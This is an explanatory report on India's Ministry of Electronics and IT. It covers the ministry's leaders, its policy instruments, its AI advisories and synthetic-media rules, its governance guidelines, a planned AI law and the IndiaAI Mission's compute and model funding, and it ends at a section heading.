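# India's Ministry of Electronics and IT: its leaders and national AI policy

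## Who makes AI policy at the ministry, and with what powers

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the central government ministry in charge of online services, electronics manufacturing, digital government and much of cybersecurity. It became a separate ministry in 2016, when the government split the old Ministry of Communications and Information Technology in two. It administers the Information Technology Act, 2000 (the IT Act), India's main law on online services. It also runs the IndiaAI Mission, a public programme approved in March 2024 that pays for computing power, models, data, training and safety research. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, describes MeitY as the "apex ministry" for AI policy. India has no general AI statute and no dedicated AI regulator, so its AI policy depends heavily on what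 MeitY writes and who leads it.

Under the government's Transaction of Business Rules of 1961, the cabinet minister decides a ministry's business, or others decide it under the minister's directions. A minister of state is a junior minister who takes on work the cabinet minister delegates and often answers for the ministry in Parliament. The secretary, the most senior civil servant, heads the administration and prepares the proposals that reach the minister. The official who signs a document may therefore not be the person who made the decision. For example, a deputy secretary, several grades below the secretary, signed MeitY's *Constitution of AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG)* (2026), the memorandum that created the country's coordinating body on AI, but it was issued with the minister's approval. The minister's control over staff is limited because the Appointments Committee of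 the Cabinet, which the prime minister heads, appoints secretaries and moves other senior officials in and out.

### The office-holders

| Post | Holder | In office |
|---|---|---|
| Minister | Ashwini Vaishnaw | from 7 July 2021 |
| Minister of state | Rajeev Chandrasekhar | July 2021 to June 2024 |
| Minister of state | Jitin Prasada | from June 2024 |
| Secretary | Ajay Prakash Sawhney | June 2017 to February 2022 |
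| Secretary | Alkesh Kumar Sharma | 2022 to 31 August 2023 |
| Secretary | S. Krishnan | from 11 September 2023 |
| Chief executive, IndiaAI Mission | Abhishek Singh | until spring 2026 |
| Chief executive, IndiaAI Mission | Saurabh Vijay | from June 2026 |

Vaishnaw, a former civil servant, took over from Ravi Shankar Prasad, who had held the portfolio since 2014 (Lokmat Times, *Ex-IAS, IIT alumnus Ashwini Vaishnaw to take charge of IT, Communications*, 2021). Vaishnaw also runs the railways and the information and broadcasting ministry. The minister makes the large decisions on AI, including the turn towards legislation. In October 2026, Vaishnaw said that the risks had crossed a "threshold" that called for a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*, 2026).

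Chandrasekhar, a technology entrepreneur before entering politics, did much of the public speaking on AI until 2024 and presented the proposed Digital India Act, a replacement for the IT Act, to industry. Prasada has been less prominent on AI, mostly answering questions from members of Parliament. He also has a junior post at commerce and industry, according to the Cabinet Secretariat's June 2024 list of portfolios.

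Sawhney was secretary when the ministry set up its first AI committees. Sharma, who served a shorter term, was secretary when it published the Digital India Act blueprint in 2023. The Department of Personnel and Training (2023) ordered Krishnan's appointment on the day Sharma retired. Krishnan took up the post eleven days later, according to SEMI's *S Krishnan*, a profile from the chip industry's trade association. Krishnan has been secretary for every AI document the ministry has issued from the March 2024 advisories onwards.

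The leadership of the mission, India's main AI programme, has been less settled. Singh ran it alongside the National Informatics Centre, the government's in-house IT service, until an order of 31 March 2026 moved him to the National Testing Agency, which runs university entrance exams. Business Today's *India AI Mission head Abhishek Singh to move from MeitY to NTA* (2026) reported that the Appointments Committee had not named a replacement. The post stayed empty until June. Vijay then received it as an "additional charge" while still running the authority behind Aadhaar, the national identity system, according to Indian Mandarins' *UIDAI CEO gets additional charge of CEO AI Mission* (2026). webindia123's *UIDAI CEO Saurabh Vijay takes charge as CEO of IndiaAI Mission* (2026) adds that Sudeep Shrivastava, a joint secretary at MeitY, became chief operating officer the same week.

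Vaishnaw was still minister on 6 December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The latest evidence for the others is older. Business Standard's *India must build chip capacity to guard against tech denial* (2026) quoted Krishnan as secretary on 24 September, Prasada was answering for the ministry in Parliament that summer, and Vijay was appointed in June.

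### Four instruments, from guideline to Act

The ministry can tell companies what it wants in four ways, which differ in who must agree beforehand and what a company risks if it ignores the ministry.

Guidelines are the ministry's weakest policy instrument. The ministry publishes them on its own authority, and companies can disregard them without breaking the law. The national AI framework, the India AI Governance Guidelines of 5 November 2025, is a guideline of this kind.

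An advisory is a letter in which the ministry tells companies what it expects of them. It creates no new law either, but it usually invokes duties that companies already have, so a firm that ignores the letter risks the ministry accusing it of breaching them. The advisory of March 2024, which in its first version told companies to get permission before deploying certain AI models, "jolted the industry", according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India.

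MeitY has since proposed requiring online platforms to follow its advisories, directions, codes of practice and guidelines as part of their legal duties. The draft, dated 30 March 2026 and revised on 21 April, would also require the ministry to issue each one in writing, state its legal basis and specify which companies it covers. The *India AI Regulatory Tracker* (2026), by the law firm AZB & Partners, still listed the proposal as a draft on 1 July. If it takes effect as written, the difference between the second form and the third will largely disappear for platforms.

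That third form is a rule under the IT Act. Parliament has delegated the making of these rules to the central government, so MeitY drafts them and publishes them in the official gazette. Rules can be made quickly because Parliament does not vote on them first, though both houses can amend or annul a rule after the government lays it before them. The ministry published its amendment on AI-made audio and images on 10 February 2026, and it came into force ten days later, though a draft had been out for comment since October. The main body of these rules dates from 2021 and is known as the IT Rules. A company that breaks them stands to lose a legal protection called safe harbour, rather than facing a schedule of fines.

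Only an Act of Parliament can create new offences, new penalties or a regulator with its own powers. The government introduces a bill, both houses pass it and the president assents. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023, also MeitY's work, set up a Data Protection Board that can impose penalties of up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, but nothing comparable exists for AI.

### Safe harbour and its limits

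Section 79 of the IT Act gives safe harbour to "intermediaries", services that store or transmit other people's content. It protects them from liability for what their users post, provided they follow the IT Rules. Nadkarni's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* describes an August 2026 case in which the Bombay High Court ordered social media platforms to remove deepfakes that falsely tied Nitin Gadkari, a cabinet minister, to impropriety over an ethanol-blending programme. Whoever made the clips is liable for them regardless of what the platforms do. A platform keeps its protection if it removes the clips within three hours of such an order, the limit since February 2026. If it leaves them up, it may lose that protection, and Gadkari could then take legal action against the platform itself.

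Losing safe harbour is a serious threat to a company carrying hundreds of millions of users' posts, and the ministry can achieve a lot with that threat without going to court. When WhatsApp planned to introduce usernames, MeitY sent notices about the risks of impersonation and fraud, and in July 2026 it was still waiting for replies from WhatsApp and other platforms. Nadkarni reports that the episode led people to ask whether safe harbour had become, in effect, a way of approving products before launch. No statute explicitly gives the ministry that power.

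The threat of losing safe harbour works less well on AI developers. Section 79 fits services that pass on what others have written without selecting or modifying it, but a chatbot composes its own answers. One lawyer told Mohanty and Sahu that the Act's definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI systems. The question was still unsettled in the summer of 2026, when Manish Tewari, an opposition member of Parliament, asked whether chatbots count as intermediaries and so enjoy safe harbour. Prasada replied that it depends on the nature of the service, what the AI system does in it and which provisions apply. If a chatbot is not an intermediary, its maker must answer for its output under ordinary law and has no immunity that the ministry can threaten to remove. The ministry's rules for intermediaries may not apply to the company at all. This is one practical reason why officials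 who had long preferred to rely on existing law began to talk about a new one.

### The committees of 2018 and the rival strategy

Questions of this kind had already come up in MeitY's first organised work on AI. In 2018 the ministry set up four committees of academics, officials and industry figures, and in 2019 it published a report from each.

Committee A dealt with platforms and data. Its main proposal was a National AI Resource Platform, a shared public store of datasets, tools and research. Committee B had to identify "national missions", fields such as health and agriculture in which the state should back AI projects. Committee C mapped the country's technical capabilities and called for training, reskilling and research. Committee D covered cybersecurity, safety, law and ethics. Its report suggested that India debate whether to recognise AI systems as legal persons, with an insurance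 scheme or compensation fund to pay for the damage they cause.

No AI statute followed. The recommendations on spending made more progress, though slowly. Five years later, the cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, with 10,300 crore rupees (about $1.3 billion) over five years. The mission's headings included datasets and skills, and its dataset platform, AIKosh, looks much like what Committee A had asked for. There was little progress on Committee D's subject. In February 2026, the Press Information Bureau still reported "insufficient clarity" on how to divide liability among those who develop, deploy and use an AI system.

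MeitY started slowly partly because NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, which the prime minister chairs, was also making AI policy. In the same year that MeitY appointed its committees, NITI Aayog published the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which picked out healthcare, agriculture, education, cities and transport for state support. Choosing such sectors was also Committee B's job. In 2021 NITI Aayog issued principles for responsible AI, which dealt with many of the same issues as Committee D. It also proposed a public computing facility for AI, called AIRAWAT, and a research centre belonging to MeitY eventually built a machine of that name. A think tank needs a ministry with a budget and technical staff to carry out its strategy. The official description of 2026 still gives both bodies a role, with MeitY as the apex ministry and NITI Aayog as the "anchor institution"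 for the national strategy.

### Who else decides

Several other offices also have a say in AI policy, and some are closer to the prime minister. The Principal Scientific Adviser, who advises the prime minister and cabinet on science, was assigned to consult ministries and give "strategic guidance" on AI regulation. The drafting sub-committee was convened by MeitY but reported to the adviser. The sub-committee's January 2025 report provided the conceptual basis for the Governance Guidelines that MeitY issued ten months later.

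The influence of the Prime Minister's Office and the National Security Council Secretariat, which serves the country's top security body, is harder to document. Mohanty and Sahu expected both to be "highly influential" because their mandates cut across ministries. An official also suggested to them that the March 2024 advisory owed more to another agency's influence than to MeitY. Neither the official nor the agency is named, and by then people in government had good reason to distance the ministry from the unpopular advisory. Still, the remark fits their wider account of disagreement within the government. MeitY favoured a light touch, while another official working on AI policy complained that the ministry was "not doing enough" about the risks.

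Sector regulators can act on AI under their own statutes without waiting for MeitY. In February 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the markets regulator, amended its regulations to make the firms it supervises responsible for the results of any AI tool they rely on, whether they built or bought it. That amendment was binding law a year before MeitY's rule on synthetic media. The Reserve Bank of India has so far kept to guidance, with an August 2025 report that makes 26 recommendations for AI in finance. The Competition Commission has advised companies to audit their own AI systems for anti-competitive effects. An Indian bank's or stockbroker's own regulator may therefore matter more to its use of AI than the ministry does.

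### The AI Governance and Economic Group

MeitY responded to this scattering of authority by creating the AI Governance and Economic Group on 13 April 2026. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, chairs it, and Prasada is vice chair. The other members are the Principal Scientific Adviser, the Chief Economic Adviser, the chief executive of NITI Aayog, the secretaries for telecommunications, economic affairs, and science and technology, a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat, and Krishnan, who convenes the group. It brings together bodies that had worked in parallel since 2018.

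The group's wide terms of reference require it to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators, look for gaps in the law, develop India's position on AI governance, and sort uses of AI into "deploy", "pilot" and "defer" according to how ready the country is for them. A surprising share of the tasks concerns jobs. The group must assess AI's effects on the labour market in advance and prepare plans for workers, with attention to informal employment, yet the labour ministry has no seat on it. The Reserve Bank and SEBI, whose work the group is supposed to coordinate, have no seats either.

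The group also has no statutory powers. It was set up by an office memorandum, which a later memorandum could undo. It can issue guidelines, but it cannot fine anyone or bind an independent regulator. Its influence comes from its members, who can take an agreed position back to their own departments. In an early sign of how it might use that influence, *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026) reported within weeks that the group would press for a single legal framework covering AI companies, including developers of large language models.

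A second memorandum of the same date, MeitY's *Constitution of Technology and Policy Expert Committee (TPEC)* (2026), set up a committee to advise the group. According to News On AIR's *Govt constitutes technology and policy expert committee to support functioning of AIGEG* (2026), the committee briefs the group on new AI capabilities, risks, gaps in regulation and developments abroad, and the group sets the direction. Krishnan, the secretary who convenes the ministers' group, also chairs the committee. Two of its other five members are academics, B. Ravindran of IIT Madras and Rajat Moona, the director of IIT Gandhinagar. The remaining three represent industry bodies: NASSCOM for software and services, the Data Security Council of India, and MAIT for hardware makers. No member represents consumer groups or civil society.

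## Regulating AI: advisories, rules on synthetic media, guidelines and a planned law

Since late 2023 MeitY has tried to regulate AI through advisories, guidelines and rules under the IT Act, and in 2026 it began preparing a law. All its binding rules on AI concern content on online platforms. It tried to control which AI models companies could release only once, in March 2024, and gave up after two weeks.

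### The March 2024 advisory

The advisory followed a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, shortly before India's general election, a journalist asked Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies were "fascist", and the reply angered the government. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then minister of state, called Gemini's handling of the question "malicious" and said it violated criminal law and the rules for intermediaries, according to the Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology.

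On 26 December 2023, MeitY sent platforms an advisory on misinformation spread through deepfakes. Its next advisory, of 1 March 2024, was a continuation of the first, according to *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. But it went much further. It told companies to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-testing/unreliable" AI model, and warned of penal consequences for noncompliance. MeitY replaced the advisory two weeks later, and Inc42 (2024), an Indian startup news site, reported the changes.

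| Demand | 1 March 2024 | 15 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Government permission before releasing an under-tested or unreliable model | Required | Dropped |
| Report to the ministry on action taken, within 15 days | Required | Dropped |
| Label warning that the model's output may be unreliable | Required | Kept |
| Pop-up asking users to accept that risk | Required | Kept |
| No bias, discrimination or threat to elections | Required | Kept |
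| Metadata or identifier on AI-made content | Required | Kept |
| Compliance with immediate effect | Required | Kept |

Inc42 listed eight recipients: Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube (for Gemini), Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn (for OpenAI's models) and ShareChat. Adobe, which sells image-generation tools, got no letter, and neither did Sarvam AI or Krutrim, two Indian developers of language models. MeitY was setting conditions for AI models, but it wrote mainly to social media companies, over which the IT Rules give it leverage.

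Founders objected at once. Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called the letter a "bad move by India", and others feared a new "licence raj", the system of permits that once governed Indian industry. Nachiappan (2024) noted in *India's Nimble AI Approach* that MeitY had not defined "platform" or "under-tested", and that it was unclear how a company would apply for permission or what would happen if it ignored the letter. The legal basis was also weak because the IT Rules did not expressly treat AI models as intermediaries or publishers, as the Internet Governance Project noted. A company might therefore have challenged the demand in court.

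Chandrasekhar replied that the ministry meant the permission requirement for "significant platforms" and that startups did not need to apply. The letter did not make this distinction, so the exemption for startups rested only on his statement. He also recast the requirement as advice on avoiding liability, although the letter made permission compulsory. He argued that platforms already had duties under IT and criminal law, and that a large platform with an error-prone model would best protect itself by labelling the model, getting users' consent and asking the government for permission first.

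An exemption by size also fitted badly with the stated worry about unreliable models. Krutrim's chatbot produced errors and fabrications soon after its launch, but the Internet Governance Project observed that it attracted much less attention than Gemini. The subject of Gemini's answer, the prime minister, probably mattered more than how well Google had tested the model.

Nachiappan reads the withdrawal as a sign of agility, because the ministry dropped its demand quickly and returned responsibility to companies. In Mohanty and Sahu's view, the government had swung between hands-off and interventionist positions since 2022. An official told them that another agency had influenced the first letter, but that does not clear the ministry of responsibility, because its own junior minister defended the letter in public. The reversal was quick partly because MeitY can issue or withdraw an advisory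 without anyone else's agreement.

### Binding rules on synthetic media

The demand for labels continued beyond the first advisory and became law. In October 2025 MeitY published a draft amendment to the IT Rules that would have required labels to cover 10 per cent of the visual area of AI-made content. The final amendment of February 2026 replaced that figure with a requirement to label content prominently, which leaves more room for design, according to Singh (2026) in *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*.

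The amendment applies to "synthetically generated information", meaning audio, images or video made or altered with AI or another algorithm so that it seems real. The definition excludes routine good-faith edits, changes for accessibility and some educational uses. It also excludes plain text, so Gemini's written answer about Modi would not need a label under these rules.

Intermediaries must label lawful synthetic content and, when possible, attach permanent metadata or an identifier to make it traceable. Large social media platforms must ask users to declare whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to check the answer. Labelling unlawful content does not make it acceptable. Intermediaries must also deploy technical measures against unlawful AI content, including deepfakes, and can lose safe harbour if they fail, according to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026).

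The same amendment cut the time platforms have to remove unlawful content after a valid government or court order from 36 hours to three. The limit is two hours for complaints about non-consensual intimate images, nudity or impersonation, and seven days, down from 15, for ordinary complaints. Although the amendment is about deepfakes, Outlook India's *Centre Cuts Sensitive Content Takedown Window To 2 Hours* (2026) describes the three-hour limit as applying to unlawful posts generally.

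Officials defend the change by arguing that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral. This is hard to dispute for faked intimate videos, which do much of their harm in the first hours. Most objections concern other material. Three hours leave little time for a person to examine an order, so platforms may rely on automated systems, which can mistake parody, satire or political comment for a deepfake. Singh reports that officials must now give reasons in their notices, but neither the platform nor the user has much chance to contest those reasons before the post disappears. Platforms also have an incentive to remove posts, because they risk losing their immunity if they leave an unlawful post up and face no comparable loss for taking down a lawful one.

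In early December 2026, MeitY advised platforms to share government takedown notices with affected users, including the alleged violation and the action taken, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). The advice does not cover blocking orders under Section 69A, a separate power in the IT Act. Users would learn why a post was removed only after its removal, and only if the platform followed the advisory.

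### The attempt to make advisories binding

Platforms would have a stronger reason to follow advisories if MeitY's draft rule of March 2026 took effect, because they could lose safe harbour for ignoring one. ThePrint's *Comply or lose safe harbour* (2026) explains that no rule currently links safe harbour to advisories, so platforms can contest an advisory or delay acting on it without consequence. The ministry aims to "strengthen enforceability" and improve legal certainty, according to People Matters' *Government plans stricter IT rules for Meta, Google and X*.

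ThePrint's *Meity moots IT rules tweaks to mandate platforms' compliance with advisories, SOPs* (2026) reports a warning from the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, that the draft would create a "sweeping power" to issue binding instruments. Human Rights Watch's *India Proposed Rules to Expand Online Censorship* (2026) objects that platforms, which now keep their immunity by obeying court orders and government notifications, would also have to obey instruments that the executive writes alone. Another part of the draft would apply a code of ethics for publishers to ordinary users who comment on current affairs.

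JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, expects companies to need a formal process for receiving each letter, reviewing it and documenting what they did. The firm also sees a safeguard in the fact that a direction would have to be consistent with the IT Act and the IT Rules. If one overreached, a company could challenge it in a High Court under Article 226 of the Constitution.

If the draft rule had been in force when MeitY sent its letter of 1 March 2024, the recipients would have had to seek permission for their models or risk losing their immunity. But MeitY would also have had to state its legal basis for demanding permission, and it is doubtful that it had one. The draft would therefore give the ministry more power over cautious companies, but it would also give a company willing to sue a clearer argument.

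MeitY first set a deadline of 14 April for comments, extended it twice and closed the consultation on 7 May. An official told ThePrint that the ministry had received between 4,000 and 7,000 emails and should be able to notify the final rules by the end of the month, but it missed that date. Its notice promised to keep submissions confidential, so outsiders cannot see how opinion divided or whether the final text reflects it. In August an official said that MeitY might notify the rule on advisories separately from the rest, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026). It does not appear to have done so by early December.

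### The Governance Guidelines

MeitY asked much less of companies that develop or use AI than of platforms. Its main policy for those companies is the Governance Guidelines, which changed considerably as they went through two committees.

The government set up the first drafting group, a sub-committee under the Principal Scientific Adviser, on 9 November 2023. MeitY published the sub-committee's report for comment in January 2025 and extended the deadline from 27 January to 27 February, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology closes consultation on report* (2025). Jitin Prasada told Parliament that more than 100 suggestions had come in, according to Storyboard18's *Public consultation on AI governance guidelines development completed* (2025).

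The January draft's principles included transparency, accountability, safety, privacy and fairness, as summarised by the Independent Directors Databank (2025). The sub-committee worried about ministries acting separately. It proposed a permanent inter-ministerial committee to identify risks, issue joint guidance and promote self-regulation, according to Adgully's *MeitY extends deadline for AI governance guidelines feedback*. The proposal eventually became the AI Governance and Economic Group.

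In July 2025 MeitY gave the text to a second committee under B. Ravindran of IIT Madras. Its members included a Microsoft researcher and a partner in a law firm, as well as Abhishek Singh, who then ran the IndiaAI Mission, and Amlan Mohanty, co-author of the Carnegie India study (MeitY, 2025). Their version put less weight on minimising risk and more on promoting innovation, according to LexisNexis' *India's new AI governance guidelines push hands-off approach* (2025). The committee also removed much of the material the first group had taken from NITI Aayog and the Organisation for Economic Cooperation and Development. Ravindran said they had avoided the word "regulation" because they did not want people to think the document would throttle AI adoption.

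The committee adapted the final text's seven principles from the Reserve Bank's report on AI in finance. They are trust, people first, innovation over restraint, fairness and equity, accountability, understandable design, and safety, resilience and sustainability. Privacy, which was on the January list, is no longer a separate principle. "Innovation over restraint" means that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over caution. Companies and regulators will often disagree about whether other things are equal, and the principle does not help them decide.

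Most of the measures for industry are voluntary. The committee wanted companies to publish transparency reports, adopt voluntary standards and give users a way to complain. It expected that some basic measures might become compulsory as the industry matured, with sector regulators enforcing them. For most harms it relied on existing law. The IT Act and the criminal code already cover impersonation by deepfake, for example, and the data protection Act covers training on personal data without consent. The committee therefore considered a separate AI law unnecessary "at this stage", given the "current assessment of risks". S. Krishnan also said at the launch that the focus was on using existing legislation wherever possible.

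The committee did find gaps, and wanted a review of the law against prenatal sex selection because an AI system that reads scans could reveal the sex of a foetus. It also recommended amending the IT Act to define the roles of those who develop, deploy and use AI. It said safe harbour immunity appeared not to cover many systems that generate or modify content, according to the full text from the Press Information Bureau. Eight months later, Prasada's answer to Parliament about chatbots was less definite than the ministry's guidelines.

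Sinha (2025), in *India's New AI Governance Plan is Much Ado About Nothing*, argued that the plan had little to offer on liability and that the government had singled out only the politically sensitive problem of deepfakes for regulation. The first criticism is slightly unfair, since the committee called for graded liability and listed clear liability rules among its short-term priorities, though it named no penalty and drafted no amendment. The point about deepfakes is stronger, because MeitY was consulting on compulsory labels for platforms in the same weeks that it presented its approach to AI as hands-off.

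### The planned AI law

The committee left new legislation to the last phase of its action plan. The Press Information Bureau's February 2026 summary also places new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities" in the long term, after ministries have reviewed and amended existing laws. MeitY began work on new legislation much sooner than the plan called for.

The government had never been entirely consistent about whether to legislate on AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering an AI law. At about the same time, MeitY published its blueprint for the Digital India Act, which mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems", but no bill followed. By late 2024 Ashwini Vaishnaw had raised the idea of an AI law to deal with contracts between creators and publishers, though Mohanty and Sahu found the purpose of this intervention unclear. At the launch of the guidelines, Krishnan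 said the government had no immediate plans for a law but would act swiftly if the need became urgent.

On 11 June 2026 Vaishnaw told the Press Trust of India news agency that the country needed a new law specifically for AI, because the IT Act dated from 2000 and AI had changed the world since. Nadkarni noted that this seemed to contradict the earlier position, though it might also mean that AI would form part of a long-planned overhaul of the IT Act. Krishnan said on 9 July that the ministry would consult different groups and start drafting but, according to Nadkarni, did not explain in detail why existing law no longer sufficed. In Nadkarni's interpretation, the government was testing whether laws written for any technology could deal with the particular risks of AI.

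The minister gave a different reason in the autumn. Business Today's *'Time has come'* (2026) reports that on 8 October Vaishnaw said the "time has come" to regulate AI and promised a consultation paper within a month. Safety would be the paper's most important subject, with deepfakes as the leading example. Two weeks later he argued that the risks now justified a law.

The age of the IT Act and the growth of AI's risks are separate arguments that lead to different laws. The Ravindran committee already knew that the Act was old, and concluded that Parliament should amend it. An amendment could still be enough if the main problem is outdated definitions, but if the problem is what the most advanced models can do, the law would need to place duties on the companies that build them, which labels and takedown deadlines barely affect. Concern about such models had reached other parts of the government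 by June, when the Reserve Bank ordered banks to submit board-approved assessments of the cyber risks from frontier AI, according to Nadkarni.

The ministry has therefore clearly reversed its position on timing. It started preparing a law eight months after publishing guidelines that called one unnecessary for the time being, and before it had settled who is liable under the existing Act. The change is easier to defend because Krishnan had promised to act swiftly if the need arose and the committee had relied on a "current" assessment of risks, both of which left the government free to change its mind.

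There is much less evidence of a reversal on substance. Vaishnaw said in October that legislation alone could not govern AI and that India needed a "techno-legal solution", a combination of rules and technical tools that the guidelines also favour. Industry would carry the primary responsibility for dealing with the risks, according to Prokerala's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). Aryan's *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within 30 days, says Vaishnaw* (2026) lists themes such as skills, inclusion and a human-first approach, which could have come from the guidelines. The ministry has not yet published a proposal for a duty on developers, a penalty or a regulator, any of which would be a real departure.

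The consultation paper was due by about 8 November. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) described it as the foundation of the future framework. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that the paper was still delayed, with MeitY citing developments in advanced AI models, amid global concern about AI and encryption. If the ministry is revising the paper to deal with those models, the eventual law may cover much more than the deepfakes that Vaishnaw emphasised in October.

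## Building AI capacity: the IndiaAI Mission, its computing power, models and safety institute

MeitY has done more to fund AI than to regulate it, mostly through the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet gave a five-year budget of 10,371.92 crore rupees in March 2024. A division of Digital India Corporation, a not-for-profit company under MeitY, runs the mission's seven components. MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), an answer to a question in the upper house of Parliament, lists the allocation for each component.

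| Component | Crore rupees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre (Indian-built models) | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills (courses, fellowships, labs) | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application development | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Safe and Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |

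Computing power gets about 23 times as much money as data and more than 220 times as much as safety. Rajani Patil, the member who asked the question, also asked how much of the money the mission had used, but the answer lists allocations and no spending. The mission was then nine months old, and the ministry was still consulting on how to finance startups.

### Renting computing power instead of building it

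The cabinet wanted at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. It chose to get them through a public-private partnership, according to PMIndia's *Cabinet approves ambitious IndiaAI mission to strengthen the AI innovation ecosystem*, an account of the decision from the prime minister's office. Companies buy the chips and run them in their own data centres, and the mission pays part of the bill for approved users.

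India already had experience of funding machines directly instead of renting them. The National Supercomputing Mission, launched in 2015, puts publicly funded machines in research and academic institutions, and had deployed 40 by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). Renting is quicker if suppliers already have data centres, and it spares the government the upfront cost of hardware that soon loses its value. A GPU is outdated within a few years and close to scrap after about eight, as Sahdev (2026) points out in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*. But suppliers need enough paying customers to stay in business. MeitY has not relied on them entirely, and by August 2026 it had also ordered an AI system of about 1.1 exaflops for a government data centre in Delhi,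 according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

On 16 August 2024, MeitY invited suppliers to apply, and it had 19 bids when the tender closed on 28 November. It accepted ten companies in the first round and four more in the second, as reported in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). They include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, as well as smaller cloud companies such as E2E Networks.

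Bidders quoted an hourly price for each type of GPU. The lowest quote, known as L1, set the price for that type, and other qualified bidders had to match it to supply the same type. Startups, researchers and universities apply for computing time through the mission's online portal. If the mission approves a project, it grants a number of GPU hours at a 40 per cent discount.

Suppose a startup needs 64 Nvidia H100s, a high-end GPU, for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU hours. At the L1 price of about 140 rupees an hour, this would cost 6.45 million rupees. The mission covers the discount of 2.58 million, and the startup pays the remaining 3.87 million, or 84 rupees an hour. The average L1 price across all GPU types was nearly 115 rupees, which the same discount reduces to 69. This roughly matches the subsidised rate of about 65 rupees that Sahdev gives.

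### More GPUs than users

The first round brought in 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s. Later rounds about doubled the total to more than 38,000 by February 2026, when the Press Information Bureau said the target was 100,000. Sahdev still put the total at 38,000 in August. In October the ministry was holding another round for 10,000 more.

These figures cover GPUs that suppliers have agreed to offer through the mission, whether or not anyone is using them. Jitin Prasada told Parliament in August that the mission had approved 237 projects and sanctioned 9.3 million GPU hours for them. Running around the clock, all 38,000 GPUs would provide those hours in about ten days.

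That total almost certainly leaves out the companies building large models. Sarvam AI, the first of them, was allotted about 4,000 H100s for six months, or about 17.5 million GPU-hours. Together, Sarvam's allotment and the 237 projects would fill the whole pool for only about a month. At the average L1 price, a 40 per cent discount on the projects' 9.3 million GPU-hours costs about 43 crore rupees, or roughly 1 per cent of the computing budget.

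A senior official told Business Standard in October, "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now." The government therefore plans to encourage suppliers to sell computing time to customers worldwide. Suppliers would charge commercial rates, since L1 prices are well below those in other countries.

MeitY has also changed the terms of the new round. The government will buy five years of GPU time from the winning bidders and pass it on to users as they apply. This guarantees suppliers an income, but the government takes on the risk of idle chips and so loses one of the main advantages of renting. At the average L1 price, five years of continuous time on 10,000 GPUs would cost about 5,000 crore rupees, more than the mission's computing budget. The government may negotiate a lower rate for such a large purchase, and users would pay back part of the cost if enough of them apply.

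The contracts would also outlast the mission, whose five years end in early 2029. The cabinet does not appear to have approved a second phase.

Abhishek Singh was chief executive while the mission built up this pool, and his record on supply is strong. When he left in spring 2026, the mission had almost four times as many GPUs as the cabinet had asked for. Finding users for them has fallen mainly to his successor, Saurabh Vijay.

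### Choosing the model developers

In January 2025 the mission invited proposals for Indian foundation models, large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks. It chose Sarvam, a Bengaluru startup, in April. It added Soket, Gnani.AI and Gan AI in May and eight more developers in September, including BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. By August 2026 the mission had approved 20 models. Twelve are large multimodal models, which can handle images or sound as well as text, and eight are small language models. The developers keep the intellectual property.

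At least six of the 12 developers had released something by November 2026, according to ANI and Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026).

| Developer | Released |
|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; Indus, a chat app |
| BharatGen | Multilingual models |
| Gnani.AI | A speech-to-speech model |
| Avataar AI | A video-generation model |
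| Soket | EKA-1, a foundation model |
| ZenteiQ | Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B, two small models |

Parameters are the numbers in a model that training adjusts, and their count is a rough measure of the model's size. Gan AI, Fractal, Tech Mahindra and Shodh AI were still working on their models, and Gnani was working on more. An official expected these models to appear over the next 12 to 15 months, so some may not be out until early 2028.

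The same official said some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the "capacity" of leading frontier models. This figure has little meaning without a named model, rival or test. A model could score 80 per cent as high as its rival on an easy test and still fail most of the long, difficult tasks the rival can do.

The government was also set to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, through convertible instruments, which can be exchanged for shares, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At Sarvam's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million. That is more than the subsidy, which came to about 98 crore rupees, a little over $10 million, if Sarvam received the standard discount at the H100 price. The stake would also give the government a financial interest in a company whose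 use of public support it has to supervise.

### The argument over Indian-built models

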